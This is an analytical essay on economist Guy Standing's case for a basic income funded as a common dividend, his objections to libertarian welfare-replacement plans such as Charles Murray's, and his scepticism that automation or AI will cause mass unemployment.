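# Guy Standing's critique of Silicon Valley and libertarian basic income proposals

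## What kind of basic income does Guy Standing propose?

A basic income is a regular cash payment that a state makes to every legal resident as an individual, with no conditions on behaviour and no means test (a limit on recipients' income or wealth). Some libertarians want it to replace the welfare state, and some technology leaders want it as compensation for jobs lost to machines. Guy Standing, a British labour economist, has argued since the 1980s for a different version, in which the payment is each person's share of wealth that society has inherited in common. His criticisms of the other two versions start from this idea of shared inheritance.

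Standing came to basic income from the study of labour markets. He directed the Socio-Economic Security Programme of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, and has held chairs at Bath, Monash and SOAS in London, according to SASE's *Guy Standing*, a speaker's biography. In 1986 he co-founded the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of researchers and campaigners. His best-known books are *The Precariat* (2011), which describes a growing class of insecure workers; *Basic Income* (2017), which makes the general case for the payment; and *Plunder of the Commons* (2019), which discusses the wealth he thinks should finance it. His proposal has changed little since. The notice for a November 2026 talk, LSE Students' Union's *The Precariat and the Commons*, again pairs ecological taxes with "Common Dividends".

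### The definition

Standing (2019), in *Basic Income as Common Dividends*, a report for Labour's then shadow chancellor John McDonnell, broke the definition into seven conditions:

- The payment is basic. It should make a significant difference to someone on a low income without covering everything, and it can start low and rise.
- It comes as cash or a close substitute, never as vouchers or food stamps, so the recipient decides how to spend it.
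- It arrives at regular intervals, probably monthly, and the recipient knows the amount in advance. Standing prefers it to a negative income tax, under which the tax office tops up low incomes by a sum that shrinks as earnings rise, partly because people in such a scheme cannot tell what they will get.
- Each adult receives the same amount in his or her own right, whatever the household looks like. Children under 16 get less, and the money goes to the mother or whoever stands in for her.
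- It is unconditional as to what people did before, what they are doing now and what they buy with it.
- It is "quasi-universal". Britons living abroad do not qualify, and migrants might qualify after two years of legal residence, with other schemes covering refugees and newer arrivals.
- Nobody loses it by earning more or by moving in with a partner.

In a lecture six years later, Standing (2025), in *The ethical and economic case for Basic Income*, gave nearly the same list.

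Disabled people would receive a supplement based on medical criteria. The definition does not specify the amount, the source of the money, or what else the state should provide, so two schemes that both meet it can benefit very different people. Standing distinguishes a payment that replaces some existing benefits, usually alongside higher income tax, from a more radical one that is added to existing benefits and funded from common wealth. He prefers the second, which he calls a social dividend or common dividend.

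### Precariat, rentier capitalism and commons

In arguing for a basic income, Standing uses the term "precariat" for people with insecure work, volatile wages and weak claims on employers and the state. He uses "precarity trap" for a situation in which it makes sense to turn down short-term work. For example, someone on British means-tested benefits might be offered a job for a few weeks. By Standing's figures, they would lose about 80% of the extra earnings to tax and reduced benefits, and when the job ended they would have to reapply and wait five weeks or more for money.

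Rentier capitalism is an economy in which a rising share of income goes to the owners of physical, financial and intellectual property. Patents are one source of this income. In openDemocracy's *Plunder of the commons*, Standing points out that many patents come from publicly funded research yet give their holders a monopoly for twenty years or more, which lets them charge higher prices. He adds that annual patent filings have more than tripled since a 1994 world trade agreement strengthened intellectual property rights.

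The commons are the things Standing believes belong to everyone, such as land, natural resources and inherited knowledge. Water is one of his examples. When the British government privatised the water companies of England and Wales in 1989, it also gave them 424,000 acres of former common land.

Standing's overall diagnosis is that owners draw rent from things that used to be shared, while people who live by wages fall behind. He also expects real wages in rich countries to keep stagnating, whatever unions and minimum-wage laws achieve. His argument depends heavily on this forecast, because someone who expected wages to recover could accept the rest of the diagnosis but see less need for a new way of distributing income.

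### The argument from inheritance

Standing's main justification is ethical. In an article for *The Economist*, Standing compresses it into a few lines, which come apart into these steps:

1. The wealth and income of anyone alive owe far more to earlier generations than to that person's own efforts.
2. Society accepts private inheritance, which gives some people a great deal that they did nothing to earn.
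3. Anyone who accepts private inheritance should accept social inheritance too.
4. Everyone should therefore receive an equal dividend on the collective wealth.

Standing builds on Thomas Paine, who wrote in 1796 that every landowner owes the community a ground rent because nobody made the earth. Standing extends this argument from land to everything earlier generations left behind.

The first step is plausible, since it is hard to imagine earning a modern salary without electricity, law or arithmetic. But Standing says "far more" without measuring the contribution of past generations, and even a large contribution would not settle who among the living should own the resulting wealth. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which binds only people who accept the second. A critic who would tax away every large estate can consistently reject social inheritance, though that critic would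 then have to distribute the proceeds and might end up close to Standing's position anyway.

The most common complaint is that a basic income gives people something for nothing, because those who work would support those who choose not to and get nothing back from them. Standing usually responds by accusing objectors of hypocrisy. In a 2017 interview, Moon Magazine's *Guy Standing on an economy that works for everyone*, he remarked that the people who object are often rich and content with their own inheritances. He makes the same point about tax reliefs, the 209 largest of which cost the British Treasury over £400 billion a year. This embarrasses some objectors, but it doesn't answer those who dislike all unearned income, including inheritances.

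To answer that person, Standing needs his other reply, that the dividend comes from rent on assets no living person created, so the recipient takes nothing from a neighbour's labour. This is a good reply if the money does come from rent. If income tax pays for the scheme, the objection applies in full, which is why the source of the funding matters so much to him.

A harder objection accepts that everyone inherits the knowledge of the past but denies that this entitles anyone to cash. Unlike a house, calculus can be used by one person without leaving less of it for others. On this view, people already receive their inheritance whenever they take a vaccine or ride a train, and they are owed nothing more.

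The inheritance argument has no obvious answer to this, but Standing (2023) supplies one in *Building a Commons Capital Fund* by basing the claim to money on the taking or depletion of a commons by particular interests. Nobody owes anything for an idea that is free to use, but a patent owner can charge for access and so owes compensation out of that income. This answer holds, but it supports a much smaller claim, because it covers only the rent on enclosed ideas and not the rest of the wealth that inherited knowledge made possible. A patent holder can also reply that the invention would not exist without the prospect of a monopoly, and a government that thought patents too generous could shorten them instead. Standing roughly estimates that a British levy on intellectual property would raise £1 billion a year, or about £20 for each adult.

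### Security and freedom

Standing's second argument for a basic income is security. The social insurance that William Beveridge designed for Britain in the 1940s works where an insurer can estimate the odds of illness or unemployment. Standing argues that the precariat mostly faces uncertainty from events whose probability nobody can estimate, such as a distant trade shift. Insurance is poorly suited to such events, so he wants an income floor in place before anything goes wrong. He also cites psychological research in which money worries narrowed people's "mental bandwidth" and pushed them towards short-term choices. In a Canadian pilot that Ontario's government cut short, 88% of recipients reported less stress. Self-reports are weak evidence, but this result is consistent with his argument. He promises only basic security, as a modest payment could not buy total security.

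His third ground is freedom, above all republican freedom, meaning freedom from domination by people with unaccountable power.

### The commons fund

Standing would fund the basic income through what he calls levies. He avoids the word "tax" because governments spend taxes as they choose, whereas this revenue would belong to everyone equally. In *The precariat, populism and robots*, for the World Economic Forum, he proposed levies on income from patents and copyright and on the 20–30% that digital platforms take from each job they broker. In *The Economist* he also proposed a levy on technology companies' use of personal data. He has since signed *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, which calls for a dividend from AI because AI relies on collective knowledge. The other large levy would be on pollution. A carbon levy alone would take the largest share of income from poor households, but equal payments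 to everyone from the proceeds would leave most of those households better off.

A reviewer for Resilience (2019) called Standing's ecological prescriptions "far too vague and unspecific". The 2023 chapter partly answers this complaint by listing 27 levies, with a very rough estimate of what each would raise in Britain. The total is £148.7 billion a year. Surprisingly, £100 billion of that would come from a 1% levy on all private wealth, while carbon would raise £10 billion, personal data £5 billion and apps £2 billion. Standing justifies the wealth levy by claiming generally that private fortunes grew by taking from the commons, which is much harder to show for a particular fortune than for an oil field.

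The levies go into a commons fund that is independent of ministers and invests the money. How much the fund can pay out depends on the resource. Oil and minerals run out, so the fund must keep that money as capital and distribute only the return. Otherwise, Standing argued in an essay for Common Dreams (2018), people alive today would spend what belongs to later generations. Norway's oil fund follows this rule and pays out about 4% a year, though to the government rather than to individuals. Levies on land, air and ideas, which do not run out, bring in similar revenue every year, so the fund could pay out most or all of it immediately (80% in the openDemocracy article, 100% in the 2023 chapter). The share for forests and fish stocks falls in between, because some of the revenue has to pay for restoring them. The dividend would start small and rise as the fund grew.

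### How much, and how soon

The 2019 report gives weekly amounts, which Standing proposed for local pilots and not as national rates. Model A replaces means-tested benefits, except housing benefit, with £100 for each adult and £50 for each child. Model B pays £70 to each working-age adult and £20 per child on top of Child Benefit. It keeps means-tested benefits but reduces them to account for the new income, and recipients lose their tax-free allowance. Model C adds £50 per adult to what people already get.

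An illustrative calculation shows how large a fund would need to be to pay such sums. Suppose it holds £1 trillion and pays out 4% a year, split equally among 50 million adults, with nothing for children. It would distribute £40 billion a year, which is £800 per adult, or about £15 a week. To pay £100 a week, it would need £6.5 trillion, roughly twice the United Kingdom's annual output. If the fund received all £148.7 billion of levies every year, earned 4% and paid nothing out, it would take about 26 years to reach that size.

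Hence the objection that a commons fund would take decades to pay anything a person could live on. In 2016 Standing conceded that the funding base "may take time". By 2019 he was denying that it need take decades, and his reason is that most of the levies can bypass the slow business of saving. He would also turn the personal income tax allowance into cash, so that payments could start by the end of the first year. With his own estimates, the 80% rule and the same 50 million adults, the first year looks like this:

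| Source of the payment (illustrative) | Total | Per adult per week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of levies on commons that do not run out | £103 billion | £40 |
| Personal tax allowance turned into cash | £100 billion | £38 |
| Together | £203 billion | £78 |

So the reply succeeds on timing if the estimates are roughly right. However, part of the £78 replaces a tax allowance. A basic-rate taxpayer loses an allowance worth about £48 a week and gains about £30 overall, while a person with no taxable income keeps the whole amount. Money paid out immediately also cannot build the fund. On these figures, about £31 billion a year would stay in the fund, which would take more than thirty years to reach £1 trillion if its returns were paid out as dividends. If all the revenue from land, air and ideas were paid out each year, as the 2023 chapter allows, only the £5 billion from minerals would accumulate.

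For a long time, then, the dividend would depend much more on the yearly levies than on the fund, and two-thirds of the levy revenue would come from the wealth levy. Collecting that levy would be a challenge because, by Standing's account, the country's residents hold unrecorded offshore wealth worth almost 20% of GDP.

The existing scheme closest to Standing's is Alaska's, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. Alaska needed four decades and large oil revenues to build its fund, which began in 1976 and was worth 113% of the state's GDP by 2018. A British fund of the same relative size, paying out 4% a year, would give each adult about £52 a week, half the adult rate in Model A.

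## Why does he reject a basic income that replaces the welfare state?

Several prominent libertarians have proposed funding a basic income by closing existing programmes and dividing up their budgets, which would raise the money much faster than waiting for a commons fund. Standing shares their dislike of means tests and of officials who supervise the poor. But he thinks people need public services as well as cash, and extra help if they are disabled or frail. He also doubts that cash alone would give them the freedom libertarians promise.

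### Friedman and Murray

The free-market economist Milton Friedman published his version, a negative income tax, in 1962. *Getting tough or rolling back the state*, a history of the debate, describes it as a wholesale replacement for the social programmes that the United States had built since the New Deal. Suppose the threshold is $20,000 a year and the rate is 50% (both figures are illustrative). The tax office then pays each person half the gap between their income and the threshold:

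- Someone who earns nothing receives $10,000.
- Someone who earns $8,000 is $12,000 short, so they receive $6,000 and end up with $14,000.
- Someone who earns $20,000 receives nothing.

Working always raises a person's income, because the worker keeps half of every extra dollar. A basic income of $10,000 with a 50% tax on earnings would leave all three people with the same totals, but it would arrive in full before anyone knew what the recipient would earn. Congress never made the swap Friedman wanted. According to Moffitt (2003), the nearest American equivalent is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earners' pay and grew very large in the 1990s.

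Charles Murray, a libertarian at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, revived the idea of replacing the welfare state with a basic income. *In Our Hands* (Murray, 2006) proposed paying every American citizen aged 21 or over $10,000 a year. People could earn up to $25,000 without losing any of the grant, and a surtax on earnings between $25,000 and $50,000 would take back up to half of it. To fund the grant, Murray would abolish Social Security (the state pension), Medicare and Medicaid (public health insurance for older and poorer people), food stamps, unemployment insurance, and farm and corporate subsidies. A constitutional amendment would stop any level of government from bringing them back. He would keep public schools, roads and the post office.

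Murray estimated that the plan would have cost $355 billion more in 2002 than the programmes it replaced, but would become cheaper than them from about 2011 as pension and health spending rose. The grant in a later version was $13,000, according to Brookings (2019).

In *A plan to replace the welfare state*, Murray (2006) argued that government had taken over jobs that once gave families and neighbourhoods their importance. He wanted to hand those jobs back, along with the money to do them, more than he wanted to save money.

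### Why cash is a libertarian's second choice

Murray says that if he had a magic wand, he would have the state not redistribute money at all, but he expects more than 90% of the population to reject that. He also concedes that some people are unlucky in several abilities at once, and he sympathizes with the wish to compensate them. So he assumes the government will keep spending the money and asks how it could do so with the least interference.

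In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski makes a similar argument. Since most voters are not libertarians, he compares a basic income with the existing welfare state rather than an ideal society. He argues that a single payment needs fewer officials, might cost less, gives lobbies less to fight over, and spares claimants drug tests and home inspections. He also writes that no libertarian would want a basic income on top of existing welfare.

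Not everyone on the right accepts the case for replacing welfare with a basic income. The Heritage Foundation (2018), a conservative think tank, points out that administration is only about 10% of welfare spending, so simplifying it cannot save much. The philosopher Michael Huemer, replying to Zwolinski, argues that a state has no more right than a private person to take money by threat, even to fund a basic income. Murray Rothbard, in *For a New Liberty*, wanted to abolish welfare without replacing it with a guaranteed income. In *Atlas Nods* (2017), the law professors Fleischer and Hemel found the "second-best" case "surprisingly shaky" even on libertarian premises.

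### Who would lose from the swap

In his 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, Standing complained that many libertarians had wanted a basic income "as a cover for dismantling the welfare state". "Cover" is unfair to Murray, who states that aim openly in his subtitle, *A Plan to Replace the Welfare State*. The more serious problem is the effect on people who now receive more than an equal share of welfare spending.

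Murray's own figures illustrate this. He would require each recipient to spend $3,000 of the grant on health insurance, and his retirement example assumes savings of $2,000 a year. Someone with no other income who did both would have $5,000 a year left to live on. A parent would get nothing extra for a child, because the grant starts at 21. Murray expects people in this position to pool their money with relatives or friends, and to turn to charity if that fails.

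A later working paper from Murray's own institute modelled a more generous swap, with about $14,000 for each adult and $7,000 for each child. Spotlight on Poverty's *A Plan to Replace Safety Net with Universal Basic Income* reports that the poorest and wealthiest households would lose and those in the middle would gain. A budget-neutral swap probably cannot avoid this, because existing programmes give more to people who are poor, old or ill, and an equal payment spreads the same money over everyone.

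### Three kinds of freedom

Standing could have left the language of freedom to libertarians and argued only about poverty. Instead, in openDemocracy's *Basic income and the three varieties of freedom*, an article from 2019, he claims that a basic income serves freedom in three senses:

- **Libertarian freedom** is freedom from constraint, including the ability to refuse an option one dislikes, above all a bad job.
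- **Liberal freedom** is the freedom to make one's own moral decisions without the state choosing the "right" one. Standing allows exceptions for children and other vulnerable people.
- **Republican freedom** is freedom from domination, even by someone who never uses the power. A wife who needs her husband's permission lacks it even if he always says yes, because he could say no.

A warehouse worker whose manager cuts the shifts of anyone who complains would gain libertarian freedom from Murray's $10,000, because she could refuse a shift or quit and live on the grant for a while. She would also gain liberal freedom, since no official would tell her how to spend most of the money. Her republican freedom would improve less, because the manager may treat her better if she can afford to leave, but he could still punish her whenever he likes as long as she stays. Removing that power takes employment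 law or a union. Standing accepts this point, writing that a basic income alone would not provide "total or even adequate freedom" and that people also need a collective voice.

Suppose she needs a $40,000 treatment that her insurance excludes. Nobody is coercing her, so on Huemer's view she is as free as before. By Standing's definition she has lost much of her libertarian freedom, because she can no longer refuse a job that comes with better insurance. She formally keeps her liberal freedom but has little to decide. She also has less republican freedom, because her treatment now depends on the goodwill of an employer, a relative or a charity.

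Murray and Standing disagree most sharply about dependence on the community. Murray expects people who have wasted their grant to seek help from those around them, and he likes that such help "can come with expectations and demands". Standing includes the "community elder", along with the spouse and the bureaucrat, among the people whose permission nobody should need. A plan that moves power from a benefits office to the neighbours could therefore satisfy Murray and still fail Standing's republican test.

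Standing is less persuasive when he calls most conservatives "intellectually dishonest" for praising freedom while opposing anything like a basic income. Many of them mean something else by "freedom". Philosophers often distinguish negative freedom (nobody stops you) from positive freedom (you have the means to act), and Neves and Merrill use both, alongside republican freedom, to defend basic income. Standing's "libertarian freedom" combines negative and positive freedom. A libertarian who cares only about negative freedom can consistently say that the poor worker is free and the taxpayer is not.

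### Emancipatory value

Standing also claims that the "emancipatory value" of a basic income is greater than its money value, meaning that a payment can improve people's control over their lives by more than the sum suggests. He bases the claim on pilots in India and explains it partly through debt. Lenders charge a great deal for cash where it is scarce, and a regular payment makes it less scarce, so credit becomes cheaper.

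For example, suppose a family owes 10,000 rupees at 5% a month and pays 500 rupees in interest. It starts to receive a basic income of 1,000 rupees a month, and with that security it can borrow at 3%. Its interest falls to 300 rupees, so it is 1,200 rupees a month better off from a payment of 1,000. (These numbers are invented.)

This mechanism is plausible in a village with expensive moneylenders, though the extra 200 rupees is still money. The emancipatory part is the family's new ability to refuse things, such as work for a creditor on bad terms. Freedom can't be measured in rupees, so "greater than" is best read as a figure of speech. The pilots also don't support a swap like Murray's. In an interview recorded in 2019 (Tazzioli, *From forced labour to creative work*), Standing explained that the Indian schemes paid people "without replacing existing welfare systems".

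He adds that means-tested benefits have the opposite effect, because claiming them takes time, causes stress and requires obedience. That is reasonable, but he extends the point to benefits in kind, and free health care seems a clear counterexample. A patient who knows the National Health Service will treat her can leave a bad employer without fearing a ruinous medical bill, and that security may matter far more to her than the cost of the care she uses in a normal year.

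### Libertarians as allies

Standing nevertheless welcomes libertarian support. In *What Was Seen as Utopia Will Suddenly Become Essential*, a March 2020 interview with House of Beautiful Business, he said that he hates these libertarians' politics but added, "I don't mind how they get there." Two months later, in the World Economics Association's *Mitja Stefancic interviews Guy Standing*, he described basic income as the "next-best" option for people at the Cato Institute who want a minimal state. He said, "We need a strong social state," and was confident of defeating their other arguments.

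Some of Standing's friends on the left think libertarian support discredits basic income. He replied that Hitler approved of the Beveridge report, and that this is no reason to oppose the NHS. He also expects people with a secure income to fight harder for their other rights.

The Hitler comparison rebuts the charge of guilt by association, but allies also bargain over what a law contains. In Solman's *Libertarian Charles Murray*, Murray told the broadcaster PBS that his "first rule" is that the income must replace everything else. If Zwolinski is right that libertarians want a basic income only as a replacement, they will vote only for the version Standing opposes. Standing would have to win the argument about services before any such law passed, because afterwards the services would be gone.

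### The objection from the left

This is why some socialists distrust basic income in any form. Socialist Worker's *With friends like these, who needs the UBI?* cites Murray's plan and calls the loss of the safety net "a nightmare scenario". In HuffPost's *Why We Need Universality In Incomes And Services*, even a supporter of basic income calls the fear of a further attack on the NHS "not a wholly unfounded concern".

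Other critics propose a rival policy, universal basic services. In *Forget a basic income*, Moore (2017) wanted the state to provide housing, food, transport and internet access free at the point of need, as it already does with health care and schools. The best-known advocate, Anna Coote of the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, argued in *Universal basic income* (2018) that giving people money instead of services suits those who believe markets meet needs best, but that people have unequal power in markets. In LabourList's *Starmer hasn’t backed universal basic income. Here’s why he is right* (2020), she added that services form a "social wage" worth much more to low-income households.

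Standing replied in June 2019 with *Why ‘Universal Basic Services’ is no alternative to Basic Income*. His first complaint is that the services are not universal. The free food would cover a third of meals for 2.2 million households that officials judged short of food, the housing would go to people in need, and the transport would be limited to buses. Deciding who qualifies would bring back the means test, and a claimant who found work could lose free meals as well as benefits.

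He also disputes the scheme's advertised cost of £42 billion a year, partly because the figure left out child care and social care. He accuses its advocates of counting the savings from their own scheme while quoting only the gross cost of a basic income. His best evidence comes from Germany's social care system, where three-quarters of beneficiaries choose cash over services even though the cash is worth less.

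These are good criticisms of free food and housing, though Standing says the advocates had already stopped mentioning those. They are weaker criticisms of the general idea. The German recipients can safely choose cash because the services exist if they need them. Standing also has no real answer to Coote's point about markets. If every tenant in a city with few empty flats receives an extra £50 a week, landlords can take some of it by raising rents.

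Standing concludes that there is "no contradiction" between basic income and public services. That is true in principle, but the two still compete for money. Shared among 50 million adults, £42 billion would come to about £16 a week each, and a government that had only that sum would have to choose between paying it out and spending it on services.

### What he would keep

In the 2016 article, Standing criticises libertarians for wanting to dismantle the welfare state, but ends by recommending an approach that "gradually dismantles the old welfare system" while building a new one. Read alone, this resembles a slower version of Murray's proposal, and Standing sets no conditions in the article on what could be removed.

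In his 2019 writing, Standing sees "no reason" for a basic income to replace existing benefits in general. He wants to phase out social assistance that depends on a means test or on behaviour such as job-searching, but only "as long as nobody is made worse off". Other benefits would shrink as the basic income grew, until they covered mainly the extra costs or lost income that come with disability or unemployment. So the "old welfare system" he referred to in 2016 most likely meant means-tested assistance, though he could have made that clear at the time.

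| | Murray would | Standing would |
|---|---|---|
| Means-tested cash benefits | Abolish them | Phase them out if nobody loses |
| Disability and unemployment benefits | Abolish them | Keep payments for extra costs and lost income |
| Public health care | Abolish Medicare and Medicaid | Keep and improve it |
| Schools | Keep them | Keep and improve them |
| Child care and social care | Abolish social service programmes | Improve access, and pay cash supplements for disability or frailty |

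The promise that nobody loses is hard to keep. Model A would pay £100 a week, so anyone who now receives more than that from the benefits it replaces would need a top-up. The first-year payment of about £78 would leave more people short, so most means-tested benefits would have to stay for years. A reviewer for the Citizen's Basic Income Trust, a British research charity, similarly read a discussion in one of Standing's books as a case for keeping means-tested benefits and recalculating them to account for the new income.

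## Does Standing think automation is the reason for a basic income?

Standing thinks the case for a basic income holds even without mass automation, though he includes automation among his reasons as a precaution. He doubts the forecast of many technology leaders, who support a basic income because they expect machines to do most jobs before long, leaving people in need of an income that does not come from wages.

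### Davos, January 2017

He explained this to executives and politicians at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, interviewed him about the precariat on 17 January 2017. The World Economic Forum's *As jobs disappear, it’s time to seriously consider a basic income* reports that she suspected "we would not have been having this conversation here" ten years earlier. In CBS News' *A salve for inequality?*, from early 2018, Standing recalled that for the first 20 of his 30 years on the subject, people thought him "mad, bad and dangerous to know".

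Standing spoke the next day on a basic income panel chaired by Tamzin Booth, the magazine's business editor. According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), he said that worries about automation had revived interest in basic income but were not his own reason for supporting it.

Neelie Kroes, a former European commissioner, thought basic income appealed to both left and right because it was flexible enough to enlarge the state or shrink it. She expected support to fall once a government named the benefits it would cut, so she advised starting with something modest. She found the least ideological arguments in Silicon Valley, whose entrepreneurs were "trying to defend their own future".

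Amitabh Kant, who ran NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, wanted to avoid the corruption in India's job-guarantee and food-distribution schemes. He proposed giving each person in the poorest third of the population 1,000 rupees a month as an interest-free loan over three years. If the payments ran for all three years, a family of five would owe 180,000 rupees. Under Standing's definition this is not a basic income, since it goes only to the poor and they have to pay it back. Standing objected that a loan rewards entrepreneurial people and so widens inequality within a village, whereas the grants in his Indian pilots had increased solidarity.

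When Booth raised the cost, Standing called affordability "a very easy one to answer". He said the money spent on American quantitative easing (the central bank's bond-buying after the 2008 crash) would have given every household $56,000. BIEN's account puts that programme at $475 trillion, several times the world's annual output and presumably a misprint for something like $4.75 trillion. That would be $38,000 for each of roughly 125 million households. The comparison is loose in any case, because the central bank received bonds for its money and would receive nothing for a grant. Standing's more considered answer on the panel was that rentier income should fund a basic income.

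### Sandel's objection

The fourth panellist, Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel, distinguished an ethical argument for basic income, under which people can still choose to work and contribute, from a compensatory one he associated with Silicon Valley. He objected only to the compensatory argument.

For Sandel, a job provides meaning and identity as well as money. If the state pays people because machines have made their skills worthless, the payment replaces only the wage. Sandel thought this bargain would be "corrosive", because society would be offering to "pay you off" for accepting a world where your contribution "isn't really required" and how you spend your time is your own business. He objected to the terms of the bargain, so a bigger payment would not help.

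Standing justifies his social dividend as a share of inherited common wealth, rather than as compensation for jobs lost to automation. If a lorry driver lost her job to a self-driving lorry, a compensation scheme would start paying her that day because her work was no longer needed. Under Standing's scheme, she would already have been receiving the same sum while she drove, as would the owner of the haulage firm, because both inherited a share of common wealth. Her payments would continue unchanged after she lost the job.

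This works only if her claim comes from inheritance rather than her own contribution. The World Economic Forum article obscured this distinction by summarising Standing's idea as saying that bankers and school janitors all contribute to society and therefore deserve a share. On that version, a worker made superfluous by machines would lose her claim along with her job.

But the dividend doesn't give the driver back her job, her colleagues or the use of a skill she spent years acquiring. She may also see the money as a pay-off, whatever Standing intends, especially if a government introduces it in response to layoffs. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, had already called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI, and *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reported that Germany's digital minister,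 Karsten Wildberger, had suggested much the same. Standing himself has not always kept the dividend separate from compensation. In his 2018 article for *The Economist*, he wrote that a basic income "would compensate" the precariat, and he listed technological disruption among the things that had hit it.

### Labour and work

On the panel, Standing told Sandel that "we need to reconceptualise what we mean by work". He uses "labour" for what people do for pay, usually under someone else's orders, while "work" includes useful activity that nobody pays for. A woman who looks after a stranger's father for an agency is doing labour. If she does the same tasks for her own father, employment statistics don't include them.

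In his 2020 interview with Stefancic, Standing called a "right to employment" nonsensical because most jobs put people in a position of subordination. He thinks a right to work makes sense only for someone who is free to refuse a job, which requires another source of income.

Much of Sandel's worry looks less serious in this light. The lorry driver might spend her time on a sick relative or a neglected river, and other people would need what she did. But the dividend also goes to people who do nothing for anybody, so receiving it doesn't show that others value their efforts. A government could attach a condition to change that. In *A Basic Income for All*, a summary of the panel, Ratcheva (2017) suggested that any condition, such as minimum political participation, should apply to every citizen. Standing's definition rules out conditions on behaviour, so respect for unpaid work would have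 to come from somewhere other than the payment.

The distinction weakens Standing's argument against predictions of joblessness. He told the panel that technology was creating more work, but that this work was unpaid. He repeated this to Tazzioli in 2019, giving their interview as an example because he was not being paid for it. He may well be right, but people who predict a world without work usually mean a world without paid jobs, and extra unpaid work does not refute them. He offered more relevant evidence in the same interview when he said that more people had jobs than at any time in history, while technology was more advanced than ever. But the number of jobs tends to rise with the population, so the proportion of adults with paid jobs would be a better test.

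### A precaution, ranked fifth

In an article for the World Economic Forum the month before Davos, Standing had given five justifications for a basic income: justice, freedom, security, ecology and, last, automation. On ecology, he argued that a basic income would encourage care and voluntary work, which use few resources.

Standing described the evidence for mass displacement by machines as "mixed". He was more certain that new technology had made it easier for companies to redesign and relocate production, and that it had added to inequality and insecurity. He called a basic income "a sensible precaution" in case something worse happened, and said it would also spread the gains if machines took over the more onerous jobs. He also predicted that restrictions on moving jobs abroad would raise production costs and speed up automation, and that workers who wanted their old jobs back would end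 up blaming robots instead of migrants.

His position has hardly changed since. In *The Economist* in 2018 he wrote that the case for a basic income "does not rest on the assumption" of mass unemployment, and in 2019 he saw no risk of it "now or in the near future". His summary of a lecture he gave in 2025 on the ethical, economic and political arguments for a basic income does not mention automation.

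Someone can consistently doubt a forecast and still prepare for it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. In this case the preparation also has to start early, because a government that waited for the jobs to disappear would have little in its commons fund to distribute.

### Why business leaders came round

Standing told Stefancic that he had been "mildly amused" to find himself speaking at Davos three years in a row and at corporate events in Silicon Valley. Leaving aside the libertarians, who want a smaller state, he thought business leaders had come round for several reasons:

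- **Predictable profits.** Companies want a stable economy, and their leaders believe that people with basic security make better economic decisions. Standing said this was "probably right".
- **Fear of revolt.** The rich worry that they "have been winning too much" and that the pitchforks may be coming for them. He thought they might be right about that too.
- **A jobless future.** Leading figures in AI, some of whom had shared platforms with him, expected machines to leave most people without jobs. He did not believe it.

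Six years later the first two were still prominent. Knight (2026) wrote in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that the heads of AI companies see a need for basic income to sustain demand and political stability.

Standing also makes a version of the revolt argument. In 2016 he called basic income a "political imperative", arguing that without something like it, support for populists would keep growing. But an executive who wants to avoid unrest has no reason to pay more than it takes to keep people calm, whereas Standing believes people are owed their share of common wealth even if they would never revolt.

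### The lump of labour fallacy

Standing dismissed the idea of a jobless future as a new version of the "lump of labour fallacy". This is the mistaken assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people to do.

Suppose a town has 100 bakers who each earn £500 a week. New ovens allow 50 of them to bake the same amount of bread, which saves £25,000 a week in wages, and the ovens cost £5,000 a week to rent. Someone who believes in a fixed lump of labour would expect 50 people to stay unemployed. But if competition forces the bakeries to cut their prices, customers have £20,000 a week left over. They spend it on haircuts and restaurant meals, which is enough to pay another 40 people £500 each. The rent on the ovens pays ten more to build and repair them. (The numbers are invented, ignore the cost of materials, and come out far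 more neatly than they would in life.)

Total employment is back to 100, but the hairdresser may not hire a 58-year-old baker. And if one company holds the patent on the ovens, it can charge £25,000 a week instead of £5,000. Bread then costs as much as before, and the saving goes to the patent holder. Jobs may still reappear, depending on how the patent holder spends the money, but income has moved from bakers to an owner of intellectual property. This is the outcome Standing expects from automation, with disruption and greater inequality but no permanent shortage of jobs.

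### The labour market in late 2026

So far, Standing's scepticism about mass unemployment has held up. The Forum's 2017 article repeated an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 47% of jobs in about 20 years. Nearly ten years later, in November 2026, American unemployment was 4.0%, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026), although hiring had stalled.

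Companies do attribute some layoffs to AI. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, cites 87,000 such job cuts in the United States between January and May 2026, a figure from the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the early-2026 pace of about 17,000 a month is around 1% of the total.

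These figures depend on what companies choose to announce. A firm with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, while another may not mention AI at all. The figures also leave out graduates whom firms decide not to hire, so the stall in hiring could matter more than the layoffs.

A German forecast is closer to what Standing has in mind. Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and thinks a similar number may appear. Unemployment need not rise in that case, but an insurance clerk, for example, may lack the skills for the new jobs.

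The strongest evidence for Standing is that American workers are getting a smaller share of national income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Standing would predict this under rentier capitalism, with or without AI. But the figure doesn't prove him right, because it doesn't separate rent from ordinary profit on new investment. It also doesn't confirm his forecast that real wages will stagnate, because a smaller share of a growing economy can still mean higher pay.

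### If AI could do most tasks

In the bakery example, customers spend the money they save on haircuts and meals, and businesses hire people to provide them. If machines could also cut hair and cook more cheaply than people, that money would go to the machines' owners. The bakers would still be out of a job, even though the amount of work in the economy would not be fixed.

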